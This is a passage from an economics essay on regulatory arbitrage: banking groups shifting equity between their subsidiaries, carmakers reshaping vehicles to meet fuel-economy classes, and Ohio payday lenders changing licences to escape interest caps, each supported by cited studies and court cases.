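Imagine a group whose bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $6 billion of equity. It also owns a stockbroker with $3 billion of risk-weighted assets and $2 billion of equity. When the requirement rises to 7%, the bank is $1 billion short, although the group as a whole has enough, with $8 billion against $103 billion. The parent can sell new shares and put the money into the bank, or it can take a dividend from the stockbroker and invest that instead:

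| Equity, $ billion | Bank | Stockbroker | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| After selling new shares | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| After moving equity within the group | 7 | 1 | 8 |

American law strictly limits loans and asset sales between a bank and its sister companies, but it generally lets a parent take dividends from one subsidiary and invest in another. *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm* (Cetorelli and Kundu, 2026) examines whether banking groups moved money this way, using filings in which holding companies report the finances of their banks and larger nonbank subsidiaries, and the money that passes between them and the parent.

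A simple comparison suggests they did. Banks in groups with nonbank subsidiaries held capital 13.9 percentage points above the minimum before 2015 and 17.7 points above it afterwards. For banks in groups without such subsidiaries, the margin fell from 9.1 points to 8.7, so the first group's margin rose by 4.2 points relative to the second's. But groups choose whether to own nonbank subsidiaries, and those that do may manage their capital differently for other reasons.

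#### Using the dates of old state laws

To get around this, Cetorelli and Kundu used the date when each American state first let in banks from other states, which groups in 2015 had not chosen. States dropped their restrictions at different times between the 1970s and the 1990s, mostly because of local politics, until Congress opened the whole country in 1994. Groups based in states that moved early had more years to expand and acquire subsidiaries of all kinds, and decades later they still own more nonbanks.

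1. Each group gets a number, which is 1994 minus the year when its home state opened up. A group from a state that opened in 1982 gets 12, and one from a state that opened in 1989 gets 5.
2. The researchers compare how much the capital of the groups' banks changed after 2015, adjusting for size, profitability and other characteristics in 2013.
3. For each extra year, the bank gained another 0.74 points of capital above the minimum. The gap of seven years in the example, which is also the median gap between early and late states, comes to about 5 points.

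Attributing the difference to the nonbank subsidiaries assumes parallel trends, and also that the old laws matter today only through the structure of the groups. Cetorelli and Kundu randomly shuffled the dates among the groups 1,000 times and never got an effect as large as the real one. That makes coincidence unlikely, but it can't rule out that early states produced groups that differ in some other lasting way.

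#### What moved and what didn't

The overall estimate of the extra capital is 5 to 8 points compared with similar standalone banks. For each extra year, the share of the group's equity that the parent had invested in its banks rose by 2.3 points, and the share in its nonbanks fell by 2.6 points. Nonbanks paid larger dividends to the parent, while banks kept more of their earnings. Groups with more exposure to early deregulation also sold fewer new shares. The groups' total equity, assets and lending did not change, so their consolidated accounts alone would not have shown the shift.

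Groups with little equity in their nonbanks sold more shares instead. This fits better with a parent choosing the cheapest way to comply than with one moving money between subsidiaries out of habit. The banks' capital also began to pull ahead in early 2015, when the minimum took effect, although regulators had published the final rules in 2013.

The banks became safer. They held more cash and securities and lost less on their loans. But the nonbanks had less equity to absorb losses, expanded their consumer lending and had more overdue loans. If a nonbank got into trouble, the parent might have to rescue it with money that would otherwise support the bank. Cetorelli and Kundu simulated a 5% loss on the nonbanks' assets, after which the parent raised their equity to 40% of assets. The average group would use 18% of its spare capital, and about 4% of groups would use all of it.

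Some of the estimates are hard to take literally. A nonbank's chance of making a loss rose by 15 percentage points for each extra year, which implies an impossible rise of 106 points over the seven-year gap. The subsidiaries also seem too small to supply all the capital. If a group has a single nonbank holding 16% of the group's equity and the bank holds the rest, moving all the nonbank's equity to the bank would raise the bank's equity by about a fifth. That is roughly 2.5 percentage points of the bank's risk-weighted assets, half of the lowest estimate. The rest would have to come from groups that own several nonbanks, from the earnings that banks kept, or from their shift to safer assets.

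It is also puzzling that the banks needed the money. On average they were already almost 14 points above the minimum, and the common equity requirement rose by only 2.5 points after 2015. By Boyson and colleagues' reasoning, banks so far above the minimum should not have moved equity in response to the rule. Some banks may have been short despite the high average, and banks like to keep a margin for bad years. Still, the records are clearer evidence that the equity moved than that the rule forced it to.

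### Lending moves too

Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues (2026), in *Banking on Nonbanks*, found that banking groups also move new loans to their nonbank subsidiaries. They studied large corporate loans that several lenders share. When governments tightened macroprudential rules, which are meant to limit risk across the financial system, the groups' banks lent less and their nonbank subsidiaries lent more. On average, the nonbanks made up for more than half of the drop.

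For every $100 million that a rule would have cut from a group's lending, the group's nonbanks replaced more than $50 million, so the share restored, measured in loans, was more than 50%. This may understate how much profit the group recovered, since the loans it gave up were probably the least profitable ones. The regulator got less than half of the reduction in lending that appeared in the banks' own figures.

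### Did private credit grow because of capital rules?

Loans can also leave banking groups altogether. Private credit, meaning loans that nonbank lenders such as investment funds make and keep, had grown to $1.7 trillion by 2023. The usual explanation is that regulators raised banks' capital requirements after the crisis, so risky business loans moved to lenders that could operate with less capital.

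*Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2024) studies business development companies, which are funds that lend mainly to medium-sized firms owned by private equity investors. These funds have to publish their holdings, so the researchers could calculate the capital ratio each would have if it were a bank. The median for 111 funds at the end of 2024 was 36%, compared with 13% for large American banks. In a version of the Federal Reserve's stress test, only one fund ended up below the 4.5% minimum.

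The loans therefore did not move to lenders with thin capital. The law limits these funds' debt, but they make up only about a fifth of private credit. Other funds face similar limits in their contracts with the banks that lend to them, so their capital is probably not very different.

Chernenko and colleagues suggest that capital rules act less directly, by making it more profitable for a bank to lend to a fund than to the fund's borrowers. A bank typically lends a fund about $65 for every $100 of good loans pledged as security. To borrow $100 million, the fund must therefore pledge loans worth about $154 million, and these would have to lose about a third of their value before the bank lost anything. Because of this protection, the bank's loan to the fund usually carries a risk weight of 20% instead of 100%.

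The table compares the annual figures for the two ways a bank can lend $100 million, using their assumptions. The bank is assumed to aim for capital of 20% of risk-weighted assets so that it would pass a stress test.

| $ million | Direct loan to a company | Loan to a fund |
|---|---|---|
| Interest received | 11.03 | 7.18 |
| Expected losses | 1.60 | 0.01 |
| Running costs | 1.38 | 0.20 |
| Cost of borrowed money | 4.50 | 5.40 |
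| Profit after 25% tax | 2.66 | 1.17 |
| Capital needed | 20 | 4 |
| Return on capital | 13.3% | 29.3% |

The direct loan earns more than twice as much profit as the loan to a fund but requires five times as much capital. With $20 million of capital, the bank can make one direct loan and earn $2.7 million, or lend $500 million to funds and earn $5.9 million. A limit based on total assets may require the bank to hold $5 million against the loan to a fund instead of $4 million, but the return on capital is still 24.3%.

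The risk weight accounts for most of the difference. If the loan to the fund also needed $20 million of capital, it would return only 9.2%, and the bank would do better to lend to the company directly. But the lower weight is justified here because the fund's investors take the first losses. With the conduits, the bank kept the risk despite a low capital requirement. A bank that lends to a fund gives up most of the risk, as regulators wanted, but would still lose money if the fund's loans did badly enough.

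Some banks, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, lend to medium-sized firms through funds they manage. These funds hold more capital than a bank and pay more to borrow, so a bank that only wanted to save capital would have no reason to use them. Chernenko and colleagues think these banks may be avoiding supervision instead. Examiners and official guidance make it expensive for a bank to hold risky loans. A bank also pays corporate tax on profits that a fund can pass to its investors untaxed. If the fund pays 0.5 to 1 percentage points more than the bank to borrow, it needs to save only 0.03 to 0.43 points in running costs to do better than the bank.

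### The looser rules of 2026

American regulators have now begun to loosen the rules. From April 2026, they cut the leverage requirement for the eight largest banking groups, which sets minimum capital as a share of total assets regardless of risk. The requirement fell from 5% to roughly 4% for each group as a whole and from 6% to at most 4% for its banks, with the exact levels depending on the group.

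The cut lets researchers test Cetorelli and Kundu's account in reverse, but only in groups where the leverage limit mattered. If the parents moved equity into their banks because the rules for banks were stricter, some of it should now flow back to the parents and the nonbanks. If it stays in the banks, the parents probably had some other reason to put it there. Cetorelli and Kundu's data stop in 2024, so the test needs newer data. The cut should also make lending to funds more attractive, because the leverage limit had raised the capital some banks needed behind such a loan from $4 million to $5 million.

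The explanation for banks' own private credit funds can be tested in a similar way. In December 2025, two of the three agencies that had issued the guidance on loans to heavily indebted companies withdrew it. If the guidance kept such loans off banks' balance sheets, banks should start to make more of them directly, even though the capital requirement for a direct loan has not changed.

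## Measuring the products: vehicles redesigned to fit fuel economy classes

Cars are easier to check than bank loans because governments keep lists of the weight, size and fuel economy of the models on sale. Researchers can use these lists to see how carmakers responded when a rule depended on one of those numbers.

The largest car markets use attribute-based fuel economy standards. The required fuel economy depends on a second characteristic, usually weight or size, so a large car faces an easier target than a small one. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, give the main justification, which is that a sliding target evens out the burden, since a single standard would cost more to meet for a big Honda Accord than for a smaller Volkswagen Jetta. But a sliding target also lets carmakers comply by changing a car's weight or size instead of improving its fuel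 economy.

Suppose a country requires cars under 1,500 kg to travel at least 16 km per litre of fuel, and cars of 1,500 kg or more to travel at least 13 km. A carmaker has a model that weighs 1,450 kg and travels 14 km per litre.

| | Weight, kg | Km per litre | Required km per litre | Extra cost per car | Litres per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the car alone | 1,450 | 14.0 | 16 | $0 | 714 |
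| Improve the engine | 1,450 | 16.0 | 16 | $800 | 625 |
| Add 50 kg | 1,500 | 13.8 | 13 | $100 | 725 |

Adding weight costs the carmaker $700 less than improving the engine, and the car ends up burning more fuel than it would have with no standard. In Japan and the United States the target applies to the average of everything a company sells, so the spare 0.8 km per litre would also help it sell a less efficient model.

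### Japan's weight classes

Japan has set fuel economy targets by weight class since 1979. Ito and Sallee used government records of the versions of each model on sale from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,200 and 1,700 a year, to count how many fell into each 10 kg band. At 1,520 kg the required fuel economy dropped from 13 to 10.5 km per litre. Between 2001 and 2008 the band at 1,520 kg held about 390 versions, compared with about 104 expected from the rest of the distribution.

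The second number comes from a method that economists had developed for studying income tax:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the counts in all the bands except those at the thresholds. This estimates how many cars each band would hold if the thresholds didn't matter.
2. Subtract the curve from the actual count at each threshold to get the excess.
3. Account for where the extra cars came from. A company gains nothing from the rule by trimming a car down to a threshold, so Ito and Sallee assume that the extra cars would otherwise have been in the class just below. They adjust the curve until the total number of cars matches.
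4. Calculate how far those cars moved on average.

At the 1,520 kg class boundary, the altered cars had gained an average of 115 kg. Across all the classes, Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kg, or roughly a tenth of the car's weight. They consider the weight gain a lower bound because they assume that no car moved up by more than one class.

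This bunching is strong evidence because buyers have no reason to prefer a car of exactly 1,520 kg to one of 1,500 kg. Demand for bigger cars would shift the whole distribution without producing a spike in one 10 kg band. When the government introduced a new schedule with narrower classes in 2009, the spikes moved to the new thresholds. Carmakers that had settled on 1,520 kg out of habit, or because their parts happened to add up to it, would have had no reason to change.

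Carmakers did not take every opportunity to lower their targets, though. A company with a car of 1,510 kg could cut the car's target by 2.5 km per litre by adding only 10 kg. If companies had always done this, the bands just below each threshold would be nearly empty, but Ito and Sallee saw no obvious holes in the distribution. Some of the cars left there may have belonged to companies whose average already met the standard. Those companies had little to gain from a lower target because Japan did not let them sell their surplus to other companies. Other companies may have missed the chance, but it isn't possible to tell these two explanations apart from the weights.

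The extra weight protects a car's occupants but makes the car more dangerous to everyone else on the road. Ito and Sallee estimate that 110 kg raises the chance that a car is involved in a death by about 0.02 percentage points over its lifetime. Valuing a life at $9.3 million, that comes to about $2,000 per altered car. Japan sells about five million new cars a year, so if a tenth of them are altered, the cost is $1 billion a year. This figure is rough because it leaves out the extra fuel and because the tenth is a share of model versions, some of which sell far more than others.

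Ito and Sallee also used the 2009 reform to estimate what it costs a carmaker to change a car's weight or fuel economy. The government had begun to subsidize buyers of any model that met the new target for its weight, so they could infer which changes carmakers found cheaper from how they redesigned models to qualify. In their simulations, when companies couldn't trade credits, weight-based targets did better than a single standard for all cars, even though they distorted weights. A single standard with trading did better still.

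### American cars that count as trucks

The United States has had Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards since a 1975 law that followed the oil embargo of 1973. They set a looser average for light trucks than for cars, and the legal definition of a light truck depends on features that a designer can add. According to S&P Global, a data company, a vehicle can qualify through its off-road ability by meeting four out of five measures, such as ground clearance and the steepest slope it can approach without scraping. Minivans and most crossovers with three rows of seats can qualify by another route. Crossovers look like off-road vehicles but are built like cars.

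Some companies designed particular models to count as light trucks. The New York Times reported in 2004 that Subaru was raising its Outback sedan and wagon slightly so that they would qualify. Chrysler had earlier given the PT Cruiser, a small hatchback, a flat load floor with removable seats, which legally made it a truck. Because it used less fuel than Chrysler's pickups, it raised the average fuel economy of the company's trucks. Like the makers of heavier cigars, both companies made a small physical change that mattered mainly because it put the product in a different legal category.

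By 2012 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, had replaced the single figure for cars, 27.5 miles per gallon (mpg), with a schedule based on footprint, the area between a vehicle's four wheels. Vehicles with larger footprints have lower targets. Resources' *Research Questions for the Midterm CAFE Review* gives one reason for using footprint instead of weight. A company that switches to lighter materials keeps the same footprint target, but its target would get tougher under a weight-based rule. Ito and Sallee mention a less technical explanation, that the rule favoured Detroit's carmakers because they are strong in large vehicles.

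Footprint is also harder to change than weight, because changing it means moving the wheels. Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012), in *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, still predicted that companies would change it. They modelled competing carmakers that could alter a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology or give up acceleration for fuel economy. According to Science & Enterprise, the model covered 473 vehicles, and their size rose in 20 of 21 scenarios. The average vehicle sold in 2014 would be 1 to 16 square feet larger, lowering fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, puts this growth at 2% to 32% and adds that the incentive was stronger for light trucks. In a University of Michigan press release, *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (2011), Skerlos compared the lost savings to the emissions of three to ten coal-fired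 power plants.

The average footprint grew by about 4%, or two square feet, between 2011 and 2022, according to Resources' *How Much Do Regulations for Fuel Economy and Emissions Incentivize the Production of Larger Vehicles*. That is close to the bottom of a range that Whitefoot and Skerlos had predicted for 2014. Trucks are usually larger than cars, so part of this growth came from buyers switching from cars to trucks rather than from individual models getting bigger. The comparison isn't exact, because Whitefoot and Skerlos predicted the effect of the rule alone, while the 4% also reflects other changes in those years, such as changes in fuel prices.

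The mix of cars and trucks sold changed much more than vehicle size did. Cars made up about 65% of new vehicles in 2011 and 40% in 2022. If the rules caused this shift, the looser standard for trucks probably mattered more than the footprint schedule.

### What buyers wanted

In 2018 Ford decided to stop selling most of its cars in North America. EPIC's *Fuel Standards Are Supersizing Our Vehicles*, an essay from an energy institute at the University of Chicago, treated the decision as a warning about the standards. Ford blamed falling demand, which is plausible. Crossovers have also become dominant in Europe, where the law counts them as cars, although European targets are also easier on heavy cars. Incomes, fuel prices and a preference for a high driving position could all have moved sales in the same direction as the American rules.

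Carmakers are thought to earn more on heavy vehicles, which gives them a reason to promote large models under any standard. But Ito and Sallee point out that the higher profits may themselves result from the rules, so the profit on each vehicle doesn't show whether carmakers would promote large models without the rules either.

Japan's step-shaped schedule let researchers separate the effect of the rule from buyers' taste. The American footprint schedule is smooth, so it gives carmakers no particular size to aim for, but the definition of a light truck has sharp thresholds. A cluster of crossovers with just enough ground clearance to count as trucks would be hard to explain by buyers' taste, because few buyers know the clearance of their own car. Such a cluster would show only that companies had altered those models, not how many buyers would otherwise have chosen a car.

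Sallee and Slemrod found bunching at other American thresholds. The government taxes cars with poor fuel economy in steps, and more cars fell just on the favourable side of a step than just on the other side. R&D World reports that they found the same pattern at the points where the fuel economy on the window label rounds up. A car that achieves 24.5 mpg gets a label of 25, and one that achieves 24.4 gets 24. No tax depends on the rounding, so carmakers there were aiming at what buyers see. They seem to have been pursuing sales as well as lower taxes, as one would expect if both serve profit.

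### Ethanol credits and flattering tests

Carmakers could also improve their official average fuel economy without changing how much petrol their cars used. American law gave extra credit for flexible-fuel cars, which can run on petrol or a blend that is mostly ethanol. It counted only 15% of the ethanol fuel and assumed that owners would use each fuel half the time. A car that did 25 mpg on petrol and 15 mpg on ethanol therefore counted as 40 mpg, even though most owners filled up with petrol because few stations sold the blend.

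Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, used this credit to estimate how much a stricter fuel economy standard would cost carmakers, which outsiders normally can't see. Flexible-fuel equipment has a known, fairly low cost. If a company uses the credit but stops short of the legal limit, making its cars more efficient in some other way must cost about the same, or it would have used more of the credit. They concluded that raising the standard by one mpg would have cost carmakers only $9 to $27 per vehicle. This estimate assumes that the companies maximize profit, so it can't be evidence that they do. But it suggests that the loophole saved them little, and that companies will go to some trouble for modest savings.

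European carmakers could improve a car's official fuel economy rating without improving its fuel economy on the road, because the test procedure let them choose favourable conditions. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) compared the official ratings of cars with the fuel that Dutch drivers bought using fuel cards. The gap widened sharply once governments began to regulate and tax cars by their carbon dioxide emissions. Reynaert and Sallee calculated that buyers probably gained overall, because the savings to carmakers lowered prices by more than the misleading ratings cost drivers. The rest of the public bore the effects of higher carbon dioxide emissions than the official figures suggested.

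Volkswagen installed software that recognized when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. The software concealed nitrogen oxide emissions, not fuel use, and American law specifically bans such devices. Volkswagen deceived regulators, as the Ecuadorian firms did with their false cost claims, whereas anyone could measure the Subaru's extra height.

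### After the fines went to zero

Congress removed the fines for missing CAFE standards in July 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) then repealed the agency's greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which had also pushed companies toward better fuel economy. In September 2026, NHTSA cut the average it expects the industry to reach by 2031 from 50.4 mpg to 34.9. The 2024 average was about 30.1, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026).

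The same rule tightened the definition of a truck, in line with the proposal that preceded it, NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025). From model year 2028, the proposal would have ended the route by which minivans and three-row crossovers qualify as trucks, and required vehicles that qualify through off-road ability to pass all four of the remaining measures. The final rule applies the stricter off-road test from model year 2030. The government expects the fleet to go from about 30% cars and 70% light trucks, as legally classified, to roughly the reverse. The Korean news report *美 'SUV 룰'이 바뀐다…현대차, 규제 완화 속 새 변수* (송, 2026) explains how this affects Hyundai, which makes about 40% of its American sales from two crossovers. NHTSA's model puts the company's required average at 34.9 mpg for 2029 and 38.5 mpg for 2030, though the fine for missing it is currently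 zero.

The regulator now agrees that its rules changed vehicle designs. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) says earlier standards led to design decisions that did not match what buyers wanted. ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* (2026) quotes the Transportation Department as saying that reclassification will remove the incentive to "add equipment and alter designs for classification purposes". The administration wanted weaker standards, so it had a reason to describe the old ones this way. Its criticism of truck classification is more believable than the rest, because acting on it made the rules stricter for some vehicles.

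Removing the fines makes it possible to repeat the earlier test for habit, because a company that raised a crossover only to satisfy the rule should now stop doing so. Japan's carmakers passed a version of this test when they abandoned the old weight thresholds, but they had new thresholds to aim for, whereas carmakers in the United States no longer face that pressure.

It is too early to learn much from the vehicles. The final rule will mostly affect models from 2028 on, because companies had already released the 2022 to 2026 models and begun building some 2027 ones when it came out. But carmakers still care how the law classifies their vehicles. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called more time to prepare for reclassification "an acute need" in its *Comments on NHTSA SAFE III NPRM* (2026), written seven months after the fines ended. The final rule gave them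 two more years. A company that cared only about this year's fines would not have asked. Carmakers plan models years ahead, though, and a later Congress could bring the fines back. Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* also reports that environmental groups are preparing to challenge the new standards in court.

Fuel prices will make later results harder to interpret. *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule* (Cuccio, 2026) describes a new oil crisis that is making large vehicles expensive to run. Hyundai sold 33% more hybrids in the United States in August 2026 than a year earlier, and the fine was zero in both months, so fines can't explain the increase. If American vehicles become more economical over the next few years, buyer demand may be the cause. Ground clearance is a better measure of how companies respond to the rules, because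 buyers worried about petrol have no reason to want a crossover that just passes all four off-road measures. If companies start raising crossovers for 2030 while the fine is still zero, they are either acting from habit or expecting the fine to return.

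## Licence and loan records: payday lenders after state interest caps

A payday lender in Ohio could move into a more loosely regulated class by taking out a different licence, which cost about $300 a year per shop. State regulators count the holders of each kind of licence, so their records show how those numbers changed after a state capped interest rates.

A payday loan is a small loan due in one payment on the borrower's next payday. The borrower gives the lender a check dated for that day, covering the loan and a fee, usually $15 per $100 for two weeks. Someone who borrows $300 owes $345 two weeks later. Over the roughly 26 two-week periods in a year, a 15% fee amounts to an annual percentage rate (APR) of about 390%. Many borrowers can't repay the whole sum and pay another $45 to extend the loan. *Consumer Borrowing After Payday Loan Bans* (Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff, 2016) cites research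 that the average customer has a payday loan for five months, which for a $300 loan means about eleven fees, or $495.

The lender could earn only $3.22 on the same $300 over two weeks under a 28% cap, and $4.14 under a 36% cap. It would still have to cover the cost of the shop, staff and unpaid loans. These costs are high per dollar lent because lenders compete mainly by having many shops with long opening hours.

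### Ohio's 2008 cap

Ohio legalized payday lending in 1996. According to Policy Matters Ohio (2009), a research group critical of the industry, the state had just over 100 shops in the mid-1990s and more than 1,600 in 2007. In 2008 the legislature replaced the payday licence with a short-term loan licence. Holders could lend at most $500, for at least 31 days, at an APR of no more than 28% including fees. The industry warned that 6,000 people would lose their jobs, but 64% of voters backed the cap that November, according to The Vindicator's *Payday lenders use loopholes to maintain high loan rates*.

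WOSU's *Former Payday Lenders Opt for 'Short Term' Loans* (2009) reports that payday lenders were applying for licences under the Small Loan Act and the Mortgage Loan Act as early as May 2008, more than three months before the new rules took effect. Legislators had written these older laws for other kinds of lending, such as second mortgages. Both capped interest at 28% or less but let lenders add an origination fee.

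On 5 December 2008 Cashland, a shop registered under the Mortgage Loan Act, lent Rodney Scott $500 for two weeks and charged him $45.16, an APR of 235%. It could have charged him $75 under the old payday law, but only about $12 for the minimum term of 31 days under the new licence. Cashland recovered about 53% of the revenue it would have lost on that loan under the cap. Some lenders probably recovered more, because they paid out loans by check and then charged borrowers to cash the checks.

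Phillips (2010), in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, an analysis for the Ohio legislature, counted the licences before and after:

| Licence | June 2008 | May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Payday (abolished in 2008) | 1,577 | – |
| Short-term loan (28% cap) | – | 0 |
| Mortgage Loan Act | 1,175 | 1,586 |
| Small Loan Act | 11 | 515 |
| Credit service organization (broker) | 15 | 29 |
| Pawnbroker | 166 | 292 |

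Some shops held more than one licence, so adding up the rows would overcount shops. The regulator estimated that about 835 payday locations, just over half of the original total, had moved to the two older lending laws by September 2009. Others closed, including about half of the 60 Ohio shops run by Check 'n Go, a national chain, which said it had fewer customers.

Licence counts can exaggerate a decline in payday lending, because a shop that changes its licence moves from the payday count to another category while still lending to the same customers. *What happens to pawnbrokers when you ban payday loans?* (2020), a post on the economist's blog *Sex, Drugs and Economics*, summarizes a study by Stefanie Ramirez in which the average number of payday branches in a county fell from 124 to 10 per million people. The blogger concludes that the ban worked and that borrowers went to other lenders.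 But Policy Matters Ohio surveyed lenders in 2009 and found every one of them still making loans due on the next payday.

Ramirez estimated that the ban raised the number of small-loan licensees per million people by 156%, second-mortgage licensees by 43% and pawnbrokers by 97%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The effect of banning payday loans* (2019). Many of the new small-loan and second-mortgage licensees must be payday lenders under new names. The growth in pawnbroking is harder to attribute, since it could come from payday lenders adding pawnbroking or from other firms serving their former customers.

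### The definition that covered nobody

Scott didn't repay, and Cashland sued him. Two lower courts held that the 2008 law prohibited the loan, but in 2014 Ohio's Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Court News Ohio's *Court Decides Payday Loan Case* explains that the law barred anyone without the new licence from making a "short-term loan", but defined a short-term loan as one made under that same law. A lender that made its loans under a different law therefore didn't need the licence.

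In a separate opinion, Justice Paul Pfeifer wondered whether legislative leaders had known that the bill was "smoke and mirrors". If they had, the state had knowingly left lenders a way around the law, and using it took less ingenuity than it seems. But WCBE (2014) quotes an opponent of the lenders who thought most legislators had expected a crackdown, and who blamed the lenders' lawyers for finding loopholes.

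Although the court had just approved the lenders' existing route, they moved to a better one. By 2018 brokers arranged virtually all of Ohio's expensive small loans, according to JD Supra. A registered lender made the loan at 25% interest, and a partner company, registered as a credit service organization, charged the borrower a broker's fee. Ohio had meant the law on these organizations to protect people seeking help with their debts, and the law did not limit the fee.

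In *Forsythe Fin., L.L.C. v. Yothment* (2022), an Ohio Court of Appeals case, the lender gave Cathleen Spellman $1,750 and sent another $3,263.38 to a broker on her behalf, so she owed $5,013.38 before any interest. The lender argued that she could have paid the broker directly, but the judges asked why someone with $3,263.38 would need to borrow $1,750. They let her claims go forward without deciding whether the broker's fee counted as interest.

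Before the 2018 reform, borrowing $300 for five months in Ohio cost $680, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Ohio Brought Fairness to Payday Loans*. The same loan cost $495 at the old price of $15 per $100. The Center for Responsible Lending (2015), which campaigns against such loans, put yearly fees from payday and car-title loans (loans secured on the borrower's car) at $502 million, twice the payday fees of 2005. Part of the increase came from adding car-title loans. Even so, the lenders had about half as many shops as before the cap and seem to have collected more money.

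The broker law was already in force in 2008, when 15 organizations held licences under it. If using it had always been more profitable, lenders had been passing up money until the cap made them look for alternatives, as one consultant said of Chile's multinationals. The increase may also partly reflect which firms survived, since six chains came to control more than 90% of the market.

### The 2018 law

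Ohio's second attempt applied from 27 April 2019. Napolitano and Parker's *Final Analysis* describes how it closed the loopholes. Lenders under the Small Loan Act and the Mortgage Loan Act can no longer make loans of $1,000 or less, or loans lasting a year or less. Brokers can't arrange loans that are below $5,000, last a year or less, or have an APR above 28%.

The law also made legal short-term loans profitable. A short-term lender can still charge only 28% interest, but it can add a monthly fee of up to $30 and, on loans of $500 or more, an origination charge of 2%. All charges together can't exceed 60% of the loan. The Legal Aid Society of Cleveland (2024) says $500 borrowed for three months now costs $95. At 28% interest with no fees, the same loan repaid in equal monthly payments would cost about $24. In Kane's terms, the state raised the cost of getting around the rule and reduced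 what a lender would gain by doing so.

One lender tried to get around the limit on 28 April 2019, the law's second day in force. April Williams asked for $500 at a branch of CheckSmart, a chain of loan shops, and a company called Green Bear gave her a credit line on which she had to draw $1,001 immediately. She got a check for $501, and the other $500 went into a "security" account that she could never use. Her debt was a dollar over the $1,000 limit. In *Insight Capital, LLC v. Williams* (2022), a Franklin County Municipal Court judge agreed that this was not a loan of $1,000 or less. But she refused to enforce the contract because the 2018 law also forbids "any act or practice to evade" the limit.

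The judgment came more than three years after the loan, and Green Bear had stopped making new loans in June 2020, so this ruling on the clause can't have been what stopped it. CheckSmart's spokesman said that the two companies were unaffiliated and that the decision covered only one case, according to an Ohio Capital Journal article that Cleveland Scene (2022) republished. A CheckSmart affiliate had bought Green Bear's debts and was suing the borrowers.

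Few lenders seem to have followed Green Bear. Pleiman (2018), in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, used a count of about 650 payday shops from 2016. WVXU reported 238 locations with the short-term licence in 2019, and the Ohio Division of Financial Institutions' *2022 Annual Report* lists 107 at the end of 2022:

| Year | Ohio shops | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Over 1,600 | Policy Matters Ohio |
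| Early 2009 | About 1,000 | WOSU |
| 2015 | 836, including car-title lenders | Center for Responsible Lending |
| 2016 | About 650 | Pleiman |
| 2019 | 238 | WVXU |
| 2022 | 107 | Ohio Division of Financial Institutions |

Short-term lenders contracted for $41 million of charges in 2022, about 8% of the 2015 estimate for payday and car-title loans. The average APR was still about 111%, excluding one company whose figures the regulator didn't believe.

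Lenders may have started using another licence, however. Ohio's Consumer Installment Loan Act allows loans of any size that last at least six months. Lenders made about 81,000 loans under it in 2021 and 258,000 in 2022. The additional loans averaged about $1,200, compared with about $9,100 for the 2021 loans. This pattern could come from former payday lenders offering longer loans or from unrelated companies entering the market.

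### Caps on a licence and caps on a loan

From December 2005, Illinois limited payday borrowers to two loans at a time and made them take a break after 45 days in debt. Many lenders began offering instalment loans with longer repayment periods, which the state regulated much less. Phillips reports that by January 2010 Illinois had 1,404 locations under its instalment loan law and 438 under its payday law.

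Texas still allows brokers, which it calls credit access businesses. The Texas Office of Consumer Credit Commissioner's *Credit Access Business (CAB) Annual Data Report, CY 2024* (2025) covers both single-payment and instalment payday loans, so lenders there have less need to disguise one type as the other.

Oregon limited fees to $10 per $100 on loans under $50,000, and a year later fewer than a quarter of its payday shops remained. Ohio's 2008 cap applied only under a licence that lenders could choose not to take, whereas Oregon's covered almost any loan a payday lender would make. In Arizona, payday loans came under the state's general 36% cap when their exemption expired in July 2010. The type of rule seems to matter as well as its wording. In *Regulation and the Payday Lending Industry*, Ramirez (2020) found that, across several states, the number of branches fell after states adopted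 fee ceilings but rose after they limited loan balances or renewals.

A company that closes its shops in one state may still be pursuing profit. Advance America, which operated in 32 states, told investors in 2010 that it might leave Washington State if it couldn't make money under new limits there.

### Where the borrowers went

Bhutta and colleagues studied what happened to borrowers when payday loan bans were enforced. They compared Arizona, Montana, New Hampshire and the District of Columbia, which all banned the loans or capped their interest rates at 36% or less between 2008 and 2010, with states that didn't change their laws. They did not count Ohio as having a ban, because reports suggested the state wasn't enforcing its law. Their data came from a large national survey of households' use of banks and other lenders.

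Far fewer people took out payday loans after the bans, but the number using high-cost lenders of any kind did not fall, because more people went to pawnshops. The poorest borrowers switched less, and fewer of them used high-cost credit overall. Credit card borrowing didn't change. Banks closed more accounts against customers' wishes, which suggests that people were overdrawing more.

These results measure the number of borrowers, and the amount they borrowed may still have fallen. The average pawn loan is about $100, compared with $375 for a payday loan. *Payday borrowing and household outcomes* estimates that households that lost access to payday loans borrowed $109 less a month than similar households, and $136 less in states where payday lending was illegal.

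The evidence on overdrafts is conflicting. Morgan, Strain and Seblani found that banks returned more checks and earned more from overdraft fees after payday bans, but in the household study bounced checks became 17% less frequent.

In Ohio, the payday lenders Cashland and Check 'n Go adapted by changing licences and continued to lend. Gains by other firms after a ban don't show payday lenders adapting. A pawnbroker that gains customers or a bank that collects more overdraft fees need not have changed anything, like the makers of disposable e-cigarettes when cartridge sales fell.

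### Lending under another government's law

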